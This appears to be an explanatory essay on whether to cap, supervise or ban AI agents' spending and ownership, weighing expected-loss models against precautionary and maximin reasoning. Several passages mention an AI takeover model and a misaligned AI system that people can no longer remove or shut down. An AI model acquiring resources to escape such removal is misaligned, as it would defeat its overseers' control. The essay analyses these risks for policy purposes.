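# Low-Probability Catastrophes and Precautionary Limits on What Autonomous Systems May Own, Spend and Control

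## The argument and the terms it uses

An autonomous economic system is software that earns, spends, trades or holds assets without a person approving each step. Trading algorithms have done this for decades, and AI agents with wallets now do it too. A precautionary limit, such as a spending cap or a ban on ownership, restricts such a system's access to resources before anyone has shown harm. One argument for these limits is that a system of this kind might do enormous damage, that money and property would help it do so, and that even an improbable disaster of that size is worth some expense to prevent. Arguments of this kind are older than AI, and philosophers, economists and environmental regulators developed most of the vocabulary, largely in disputes over pollution.

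A firm might want an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself) to renew its software licences, buy cloud computing and book travel. The agent needs a way to pay. The firm can give it a card with a spending limit, let it draw on the company account, or set up a wallet that belongs to the agent, which it uses to receive payments from customers and pay its suppliers.

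All three arrangements exist in some form in late 2026. The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) that Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate offer corporate cards for agents, with spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies. Its *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) recommends a halfway arrangement for firms considering giving software access to the company account, in which the treasury department keeps the money in one place and the software receives only a programmable authority to commit it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model either controls a wallet's private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign.

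The card limits what the agent can spend, while the account exposes whatever balance the company keeps in it. With the wallet, the agent keeps the money after the task is over. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a break-even condition for when this starts to matter, E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and C is the cost of its model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Past that point, the agent can cover its own costs. The firm can still stop it, because the agent runs on a particular host or under an account tied to somebody's identity, and shutting that down disables the agent whatever its balance.

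### The four premises

Most of what the firm has to worry about is ordinary, such as duplicate orders. The argument from catastrophe concerns something much rarer. It has four premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by an autonomous system is possible, though improbable.
2. Access to resources raises the probability of such a catastrophe, or its size.
3. Limits on access would lower the risk at a tolerable cost.
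4. A reduction of that kind is worth buying even when the probability is low or unknown.

Therefore firms, developers and governments should limit that access.

"Catastrophe" here may mean insolvency for the firm or, for everyone else, a market collapse or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend) that people can no longer remove. The difference matters for who should decide. A firm whose agent empties the company account bears most of the loss itself. When a collapse spreads, most of the loss falls on other people, and the firm has little reason to consider their share when it chooses between a card and a wallet for its agent.

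The premises about possibility, resources and cost are factual claims, so evidence can in principle support or undermine them. The fourth premise, that the reduction in risk is worth the cost, is a claim about how to choose, and no record of incidents will settle it. A critic needs to refute only one of the four. For example, someone who thinks a dangerous system would steal what it needed can accept that resources make it more dangerous and still deny that a spending cap would help.

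The argument is also different for each limit, because what counts as a tolerable cost depends on the limit. A good case for a monthly cap may therefore be a very poor case for a ban on ownership.

### Resources and the range of limits

Resources are money, property, computing power, accounts and credentials, and the paid labour of people or other agents. The list is long because an agent can turn some of these into others. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure on which agents could trade, lists hiring specialised agents among the things a financially autonomous agent would pay for. A limit on money restricts the other resources only where the agent has to buy them. An agent that holds the administrator password to the firm's cloud account can use a great deal of computing power without charging its payment card.

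The mildest limit is a cap on each payment. If the firm sets it at $200, no single mistake costs more than that, but a thousand payments still come to $200,000. A cap on the total closes this gap but doesn't restrict what the money buys. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote and buys from another seller, the purchase is within the limit but outside the approval. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The family authorises every payment and every merchant delivers, but the agent has booked nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend.

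Human approval is stricter. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires a person to approve each purchase. Firms already place similar checks on their own staff. In the survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers required two approvals or a callback before money left the company. But software that waits for a person at every step is no longer an autonomous economic system, and Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, calls it "a faster checkout button, not an agent." Under a middle course, which Mao and colleagues class as supervised operation, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.

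Under a ban on ownership, the agent may spend the firm's money with permission but has none of its own. Whatever it earns goes to the firm, and when the firm withdraws permission, the agent has nothing left to spend. A firm can adopt this ban as policy, or a legislature can make it law. The most severe limit is not to deploy the system. A partial limit blocks one route to one kind of resource and leaves the agent running. For example, JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with credit cards that its customers hand over to them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

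The order from mild to severe is only rough. For an agent that makes thousands of small payments a day, requiring approval for each one would hamper it far more than a ban on ownership. The line between non-deployment and the other limits is sharper. In safety engineering terms, non-deployment is inherent safety, while caps, approvals and ownership bans are secondary prevention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that inherent safety removes a hazard, for example by replacing an inflammable material, while secondary prevention leaves the hazard in place and guards against ignition. Engineers prefer removal where possible, because an unforeseen chain of events can always set off a hazard that is still there.

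### Risk, uncertainty and expected loss

The word "risk" has several technical meanings. In one, standard in many disciplines since an American study of reactor safety in 1975, the risk of an accident is its probability multiplied by its severity. In another, a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities are known. In the premises above, the word loosely means the chance and size of a harm taken together.

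Suppose the firm lets its agent draw on the company account, and suppose a year can go in three ways. The figures are invented.

| What happens in the year | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.900 | $0 | $0 |
| The agent places mistaken orders | 0.099 | $10,000 | $990 |
| The agent empties the account | 0.001 | $5,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | | | $5,990 |

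The expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. More than four fifths of it comes from an event with a chance of one in a thousand. That chance is the firm's tail risk, the chance of an outcome far worse than usual. The firm would learn very little about it from experience. Over a hundred years at these odds, the probability that the agent never empties the account is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%, and in that case the firm would record an average loss of about $1,000 a year. The table may also understate the risk, because it has a largest possible loss. In a fat tail, extreme losses become rarer only slowly as they grow larger, and there may be no size beyond which the firm can safely ignore them.

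The firm could cap the agent's total spending at $50,000 a year. If the cap holds and the agent can do damage only by spending money, the worst loss drops from $5,000,000 to $50,000 and the expected loss from $5,990 to $1,040. By this calculation, the cap is worth having as long as it costs the firm no more than $4,950 a year in missed bargains and staff time.

The cap's value depends on the 0.001 probability, for which the firm has little evidence. It can estimate the rate of mistaken orders from logs, but it has hardly any data on how often an agent empties an account, because this type of agent has existed for only a few months. If the true probability is one in 100,000, the cap saves $49.50 a year; if it is one in a hundred, the cap saves $49,500. A firm that cannot justify one figure over another faces Knightian uncertainty, meaning that it can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign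 them probabilities. The term is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable from unmeasurable chances in 1921. The worst-case rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is one proposal for choosing without probabilities.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reserves the term "ignorance" for cases in which the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The boundary between risk and uncertainty is also less firm than the definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people hardly ever know a probability for certain outside textbook examples with dice and coins, so treating a decision as one under risk is a choice to simplify. That simplification is harmless for a machine part with a long record of failures, but it may hide most of the problem when the decision concerns a new kind of agent.

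### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Environmental regulators faced the same gap in the table half a century ago. In the 1970s German scientists and officials were trying to deal with *Waldsterben*, the death of forests, and suspected air pollution but could not prove it. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), they developed a rule of acting against serious or irreversible threats before there was strong proof of harm. They called it *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of foresight or precaution, and the agency traces it to the Clean Air Act of 1974. A 1985 government report on that act added a condition of proportionality between the cost of prevention and its likely benefit. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives a slightly later date, placing the first mention in German legislation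 in 1976. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, the federal government made precaution a guiding principle in its environmental report that same year.

The idea passed from Germany into the declarations of the North Sea conferences of the 1980s and then into the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, states that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle.

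Six years later the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and they went further. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. The strong form of the principle makes that proof a condition of starting, so no activity may begin until somebody has shown it to be safe. The Wingspread text stops slightly short of this, since it calls for precautionary measures and a review of alternatives but not for a halt in every case. Many versions lie in between. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty definitions, from some that no reasonable person could reject to others that would overturn regulatory policy.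 Critics use this range to argue that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on how one reads it. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* sets out to answer this dilemma.

Under the weak form, the firm's finance director cannot reject a spending cap merely because nobody has proved that the agent will drain the account, but the form does not specify how low the cap should be. Under the strong form, the agent gets no wallet, and perhaps no card, until its vendor has shown that the arrangement is safe. It is not obvious what would count as showing that.

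The four-premise argument needs only the weak form, because it has separate premises about the drawbacks and value of limits. In the closest version in the literature, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher David Resnik holds that one should take reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". He calls a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for taking it seriously, such as a precedent or a good analogy, even if it is not probable. The word "possible" in the first premise is best read the same way, because if bare logical possibility were enough, the argument would justify limits on anything.

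### Who stands where

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that precaution is already a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate AI's potential existential risk. Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) argues more modestly that policymakers should address AI's risks now even though they are hard to quantify. On the other side, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) holds that frameworks derived from the principle suit older data-driven systems better than large language models, and prefers rules for specific applications. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) presents a choice between a precautionary legal default and a "proactionary" one, which favours letting innovation go ahead. These papers are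 about AI in general. The dispute over what AI systems may own, spend and control is narrower, and its sides are partly different. *The Agent Economy* treats financial autonomy as essential because agents without it remain dependent on human sponsors. Wagman would stop requiring approval for each purchase, but wants verifiable mandates, rules on who bears the loss and a duty of loyalty to the user. Some writers go further and argue that owning property would make AI systems safer. Chief financial officers are more cautious. PYMNTS found that 52% would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity or the timing of payments, and that fewer than one in three would let it reallocate a budget.

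## The case from expected loss

The simplest defence of the fourth premise is that a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh a small, certain cost. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that nobody has to think an AI catastrophe is likely to want to prevent it, because even a 1% probability would justify economically large measures. People who argue this way treat a catastrophe as the firm could treat an emptied account, and buy protection if it costs less than the expected loss it removes.

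### The break-even condition

Suppose a catastrophe would cost L and has a yearly probability p. A limit costs C a year and lowers the probability to q. Without the limit, the expected loss is pL a year. With it, society still bears an expected loss of qL and pays C as well. The limit is worth having when qL + C is less than pL, which rearranges to

p − q > C/L.

If a limit costs an economy $1 billion a year in compliance and lost business, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, then C/L is 1 in 10,000. The limit has to lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000 to be worth its cost. A cut from 1% to 0.99% would break even, as would a cut from 1 in 10,000 to zero.

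Only the difference between p and q appears in the condition, so a high probability of disaster is no reason to adopt a limit that wouldn't reduce it. The probability also caps what a limit can be worth, because a limit can't remove more risk than exists. At a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, even a perfect limit would be worth only $100 million a year. To meet the condition, the $1 billion limit has to remove a tenth of the risk if the probability is 1 in 1,000, but only a hundredth if it is 1 in 100.

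Some limits, like the $50,000 cap on the firm's agent, reduce the size of the loss but not its probability. If M is the loss still possible under the limit, the general condition is that C is less than pL − qM.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same arithmetic to pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. They put that yearly chance at about 1%, because pandemics this bad have come roughly once a century. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes that autonomous systems might cause. The condition also requires L to be finite, which it would not be if the distribution of losses had a sufficiently fat tail.

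### Paying extra to reach zero

In this example, cutting the probability by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1 billion whatever the starting probability, so eliminating the risk has no extra value. Many people would nevertheless pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount, a tendency psychologists call zero-risk bias. In a 2001 experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, the typical subject would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, so the first percentage point was worth $7 and the other 98 together were worth $3. The US Food Additives Amendment of 1958 similarly banned carcinogenic additives, however small the chance that they would cause cancer.

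In a debate about limits, the bias towards eliminating a risk entirely favours bans. Suppose a spending cap lowers one risk from 5 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, while a ban on ownership costs the same and eliminates a separate risk of 1 in 10,000. If the two losses are equally large, the cap is worth twice as much, although only the ban's supporters can say they have eliminated a danger. Eliminating a risk may also save money, since a firm whose agents have no wallets need not pay anyone to monitor them. Those savings should be counted at their actual size in the cost term, C.

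### Posner and the price of a life

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and legal economist, brought this reasoning to a wide audience in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book covers asteroid impacts, runaway reactions in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner argued that all four risks deserved more thought and a stronger response than they were getting, and that they could be assessed with a simple cost-benefit framework.

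Such a framework requires putting a price on lives. Regulators base the price on the money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $600 for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $6 million for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Sunstein reports in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that the US Environmental Protection Agency used a figure of about $6.1 million, based mostly on studies of workplace risks and consumer products.

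In a talk that Reason reported, Posner estimated the cost of a terrorist-released plague that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the deaths come to $700 trillion, and Posner added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That research met the break-even condition if it lowered the yearly probability of an attack by 1 in 500,000.

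Posner put a lower price per person on human extinction. A hostile review in Mises Daily, which regards the whole exercise as absurd, quotes his total as $600 trillion. Spread over everyone alive in 2004, that is less than $100,000 per person, against $7 million for each American in the bioterrorism case. A limit that is easily justified at the higher price may not be justified at the lower one.

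The accelerator case shows that expected loss also depends heavily on the probability. A writer for The Harvard Crimson cited a figure from Posner's book of 600 expected deaths over a decade, which corresponds to a 1 in 10 million chance that an accelerator kills six billion people. The Harvard physicists the writer consulted unanimously rejected the figure, and one wrote that no accelerator posed any such risk. The multiplication is correct whichever probability is used. The dispute over fanaticism is about whether a probability as small as 1 in 10 million should determine a decision at all.

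### How much to spend

Shulman and Thornley offer a more careful calculation of this type. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of an event that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. It would then save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the figure to $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. The benefits therefore exceed the cost, and they would still do so if the package lowered the risk by only 0.07 points.

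The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and they claim that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. They may be right, but the argument depends on this estimate more than on any other, and it is the hardest to check.

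Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best amount to spend. The starting point is simple. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during COVID-19, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%. But money does not remove the whole risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. Jones writes the risk that remains after spending x as

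δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In the main case δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one half. A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different amounts.

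| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in the third of runs where the risk was very small or the measures were ineffective. An initial risk of 0.1%, with everything else as in the main case, is enough to make the best amount zero. This follows from the break-even condition, since there is no reason to spend the first dollar if it reduces expected loss by less than a dollar.

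Counting future generations raises the total quickly. The 29.5% in the table comes from adding just one generation, as large as the present one, and valuing each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. Counting every generation that might live could justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley leave them out for this reason, arguing that no democratic government could sustain such a policy. Future generations add less to the total if later catastrophes would probably cut the future short anyway.

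Some evidence suggests that governments value preventing extinction much less than these models assume. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, estimates this value from American spending on asteroid defence. About $3 billion reduced the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population by 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million people, that is roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. Chevalier leaves the explanation open. The public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or it may be unable to judge such small probabilities. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. The asteroid budget is therefore weak evidence of what people ought to pay, but it does suggest that a government would be unwilling to spend 15.8%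 of GDP.

### How much risk to accept in exchange for growth

In a related set of models, the risk of catastrophe comes with a benefit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In this model, society should keep using AI while the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to yearly consumption per person, is below the growth rate. An American year of life is worth about six times yearly consumption per person, and 1% times six is 6%, so people should accept the risk at first. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten, because the risk multiplied by the ratio then equals the 10% growth rate.

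When that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, called curvature here. At a curvature of 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar; at 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. With a curvature of 1, Jones's society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. The yearly risk matters just as much. At a yearly risk of 2%, the product is 12%, which exceeds the growth rate, so nobody should switch the AI on even at a curvature of 1.

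In a second model, Jones treats extinction risk as a single gamble at the start and calculates the highest probability worth accepting. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do much the same for an AI that takes over society's main decisions. After the takeover, consumption grows by 30% a year if the AI shares human goals, and everyone dies immediately if it does not. Without the takeover, growth stays at 1.75%. In their main case, with a curvature of 1.5 and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, a planner acting for humanity would accept at most a 0.28% probability of extinction.

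| Curvature | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: 10% growth and half the mortality | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

At a curvature of 2, the risk thresholds in the two models differ by a factor of several thousand, and the model with faster growth allows less risk, although it might be expected to allow more. The models differ in how much better they assume life could still become. Above a curvature of 1, utility has a maximum, however much people consume. Jones chooses the scale so that a year of life has its observed value, which puts Americans today at six sevenths of that maximum. The thresholds of Growiec and Prettner imply that people already enjoy about 99.5% of it at a curvature of 1.5, and more than 99.99% at 2. With so little left to gain,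 hardly any risk is worth taking. The 0.28% therefore results largely from how the model scales the value of present life, and it would be a mistake to read it as a safety standard.

Economists also disagree about the curvature. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because most estimates from individual behaviour are that high, though they warn that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to human extinction. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, infers only 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value of life rises with income. At 0.7, the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would in most cases build the AI at any probability of extinction short of certainty. The values economists defend therefore imply policies ranging from near-total refusal to near-total acceptance of the risk.

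If AI halved mortality as well as raising consumption, Jones's threshold for acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Giving more weight to the future lowers the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only raises consumption, even without limit, but raises it to 91% if AI also halves mortality, because all later generations would live longer too.

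Growiec and Prettner then ask what the planner would pay to make the AI safe. Using a curvature of 1, which they consider cautious, they find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The amount is so large because extinction would cut off a future of 30% annual growth. To remove an immediate risk of 1% and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years, the planner would pay at least a tenth of consumption. The paper presents this as the case of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose estimate of doom is below 0.01%. The comparison is misleading because the paper's own reconstruction of LeCun's figure includes a one in two chance that such an AI arrives and a one in a hundred chance that it takes over, whereas the payment calculation assumes the takeover has already happened.

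### From AI as a whole to limits on resources

None of these models contains a spending cap or an ownership ban, and some apply to such limits better than others. The thresholds apply to the choice between having an advanced AI and doing without it, so they bear on non-deployment, whereas a company that caps its agents' wallets keeps most of the benefits of AI. The 87.5% is a price for complete safety, which no cap can deliver. Jones's spending model comes closest because it allows for measures that remove only part of the risk, but the fit is still loose because the cost of a limit is mostly the business that agents would otherwise have done. As Lashkari notes, most proposals for making AI safer also affect how it develops, so the cost of safety is hard to separate from the cost of slower progress.

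Jones's figures still allow a rough check. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A risk of 1% over ten years is about 0.1% a year, so the expected loss is $3.4 trillion a year. A limit that cost the United States $1 billion a year would have to remove only 0.03% of the risk to break even. A limit that cost 1% of GDP, about $310 billion, would have to remove 9% of the risk, or around 90% if each life were given a tenth of that value, as in the asteroid budget.

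The value of a safeguard depends on which others are in place. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, a society that has averted one catastrophe is somewhat less willing to pay to avert the next, so judging each project alone can mislead. A similar problem arises among safeguards against the same catastrophe. If better training has already made a harmful agent unlikely, a cap on its funds removes less risk. Shulman and Thornley's package is also a weak guide to the value of single measures, because they allot at most $10 billion of it to AI safety and governance and don't separately estimate what that part achieves.

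For a limit on resources, the reduction p − q is best treated as the product of three factors, which are the probability of the catastrophe, the share of cases in which the system needs the restricted resources, and the fraction of those cases in which the limit holds. If the $10 trillion loss has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, ten times the cost of the $1 billion limit. But if the system needs the restricted resources in only 10% of cases, and the limit holds in only 20% of those, the limit prevents an expected loss of just $200 million a year, a fifth of its cost. Jones, Shulman and Thornley, and Growiec and Prettner estimate neither of the last two factors.

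## The case from the worst outcome when probabilities are unknown

The expected-loss argument requires a probability, and nobody has a well-founded one for an agent that empties an account, let alone for a misaligned AI system that people can no longer remove. American agencies have had to support significant regulations with cost-benefit analysis since 1981. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), this technique suits harms whose probability analysts can quantify with reasonable confidence, and decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes. The worst-case rule, or maximin, needs no probabilities because it compares only the worst outcome of each option.

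Suppose, again with invented figures, that the firm's agent could save the firm at most $200,000 a year, and that a spending cap would reduce this by $10,000 because the agent would miss some bargains.

| Option | Best outcome in a year | Worst outcome in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent draws on the company account | +$200,000 | −$5,000,000 |
| Agent has a $50,000 yearly cap | +$190,000 | −$50,000 |
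| No agent | $0 | $0 |

Under the worst-case rule, the firm should do without the agent, because that is the only option with no possible loss. The answer would be the same if the agent could save $20 million a year, because the firm compares only the worst outcomes. Few people would run a business this way, and the rule's serious defenders apply it only in special circumstances.

### When the rule makes sense

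The best-known account of those circumstances comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would attend to the worst place. Rawls did not think the rule held in general. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought it plausible:

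1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that the rule secures.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls considered the case for the rule strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. The firm meets the first because its agent is new. It meets the third if a loss of $5 million would close the business. Whether it meets the second depends on which two rows of the table it compares. It gives up $10,000 of possible gain by moving from the account to the cap, which it may hardly notice, but $190,000 by moving from the cap to no agent.

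Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, turned Rawls's three conditions into the principle that regulators should take precautions against the worst outcome when all three hold. The paper illustrates the intuition with two options. Option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. When the probabilities are unknown, most people would take B, which is also the choice under the worst-case rule. Sunstein points out that the choice could change if A were almost certain to bring the $100 and B almost certain to bring the slap. The extra $50 is also a small sum, and some people would at least hesitate if A offered $100 million.

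Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the harm may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. He reads the second condition more loosely than Rawls, whose chooser hardly cares about further gains. For Gardiner, it is enough that the cost is bearable compared with the possible harm. This looser reading extends the principle to many more cases, but applying it requires a rough comparison of costs and benefits, which the worst-case rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

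Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. Without this restriction, anyone could defeat any proposal by inventing a worse disaster. But as Sunstein notes, calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. The requirement also creates a sharp threshold, above which a disaster determines the whole decision and below which it is ignored. Two people who differ slightly about how realistic it is that an agent could seriously disrupt a market may therefore reach opposite conclusions about what the agent should be allowed to own.

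A reply, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution. It takes examples from navigation, where several precautionary practices are used together, and argues that no single scale of strength can rank them. Limits on autonomous systems' resources are also hard to rank this way.

### Sunstein's catastrophe principle

Sunstein is a prominent critic of strong precaution, which in his view contradicts itself, but he makes an exception for catastrophes. Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of the book *Laws of Fear*, proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for disasters to which nobody can assign probabilities. A year later it had become the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle: when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst of them.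 (A companion principle, in Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, deals with harms that nobody can undo.)

Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds for the principle. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Third, uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown, differs from risk, where they are known. The first two grounds are reasons to calculate expected losses properly and act on them promptly, so only the third supports a separate rule for unknown probabilities.

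Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the worst-case rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but lists four conditions under which it becomes attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend eliminating the worst outcome anyway. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and fat tails.

### Four objections

The 2024 paper considers four objections to using the rule under Knightian uncertainty, from the weakest to the strongest. One is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, it should pay the dollar, and it needs no special principle to see why. Sunstein largely accepts this but replies that real disputes are seldom so easy. Doing everything possible against climate change now would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment,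 and eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The interesting question is therefore whether to follow the rule when it means sacrificing a lot, which requires giving up the second condition. If a limit really sacrifices little, however, the argument for it succeeds easily even if the rule is trivial, and the only dispute left is whether the sacrifice is as small as the limit's supporters believe.

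Economists including Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi criticised Rawls's use of the worst-case rule in the 1970s, mainly because they thought only someone with infinite risk aversion would adopt it. Suppose one option brings great wealth with a probability of 99.9999% and a terrible outcome otherwise, while another brings a very bad outcome with a probability of 60% and an almost terrible one otherwise. The rule recommends the second option, which is absurd. Sunstein answers that the example supplies probabilities, and the rule is meant for cases without them. He concedes that the objection has force when the probability lies within a known low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. His reply is correct, but even without probabilities, somebody who follows the rule will give up any gain, however large, to make the worst outcome slightly less bad.

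Milton Friedman and others, following the statistician Leonard Savage, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argued that people choosing whether to fly or drive behave as if they had assigned probabilities to accidents, so an observer can infer those probabilities from their choices. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. He also describes an urn with 250 balls in undisclosed proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. A person can decide whether to draw, but an observer can't learn the proportions from that decision. Sunstein similarly doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

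The two sides disagree about whether a subjective probability should guide action when little evidence supports it. Friedman's side can argue that the firm has to choose between the card and the account whatever it knows, and that a rough probability at least forces it to be consistent. Sunstein's side can argue that consistency is worth little if the number is arbitrary. The principle of insufficient reason, a popular way to produce such a number, treats all outcomes as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Applied to the three outcomes in the firm's earlier table (nothing goes wrong, mistaken orders, an emptied account), it gives the emptied account a probability of one in three. If the firm split mistaken orders into duplicate orders and wrong orders, that probability would drop to one in four, although the agent had not changed.

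The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often put a probability within a range, such as 1% to 5%, even if they can't say where in the range it lies, and sometimes the range is enough to decide. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead. The firm's cap could likewise be worth anything from $49.50 to $49,500 a year. The range would settle whether to have the cap if its cost fell outside it, but the cap costs $10,000 a year.

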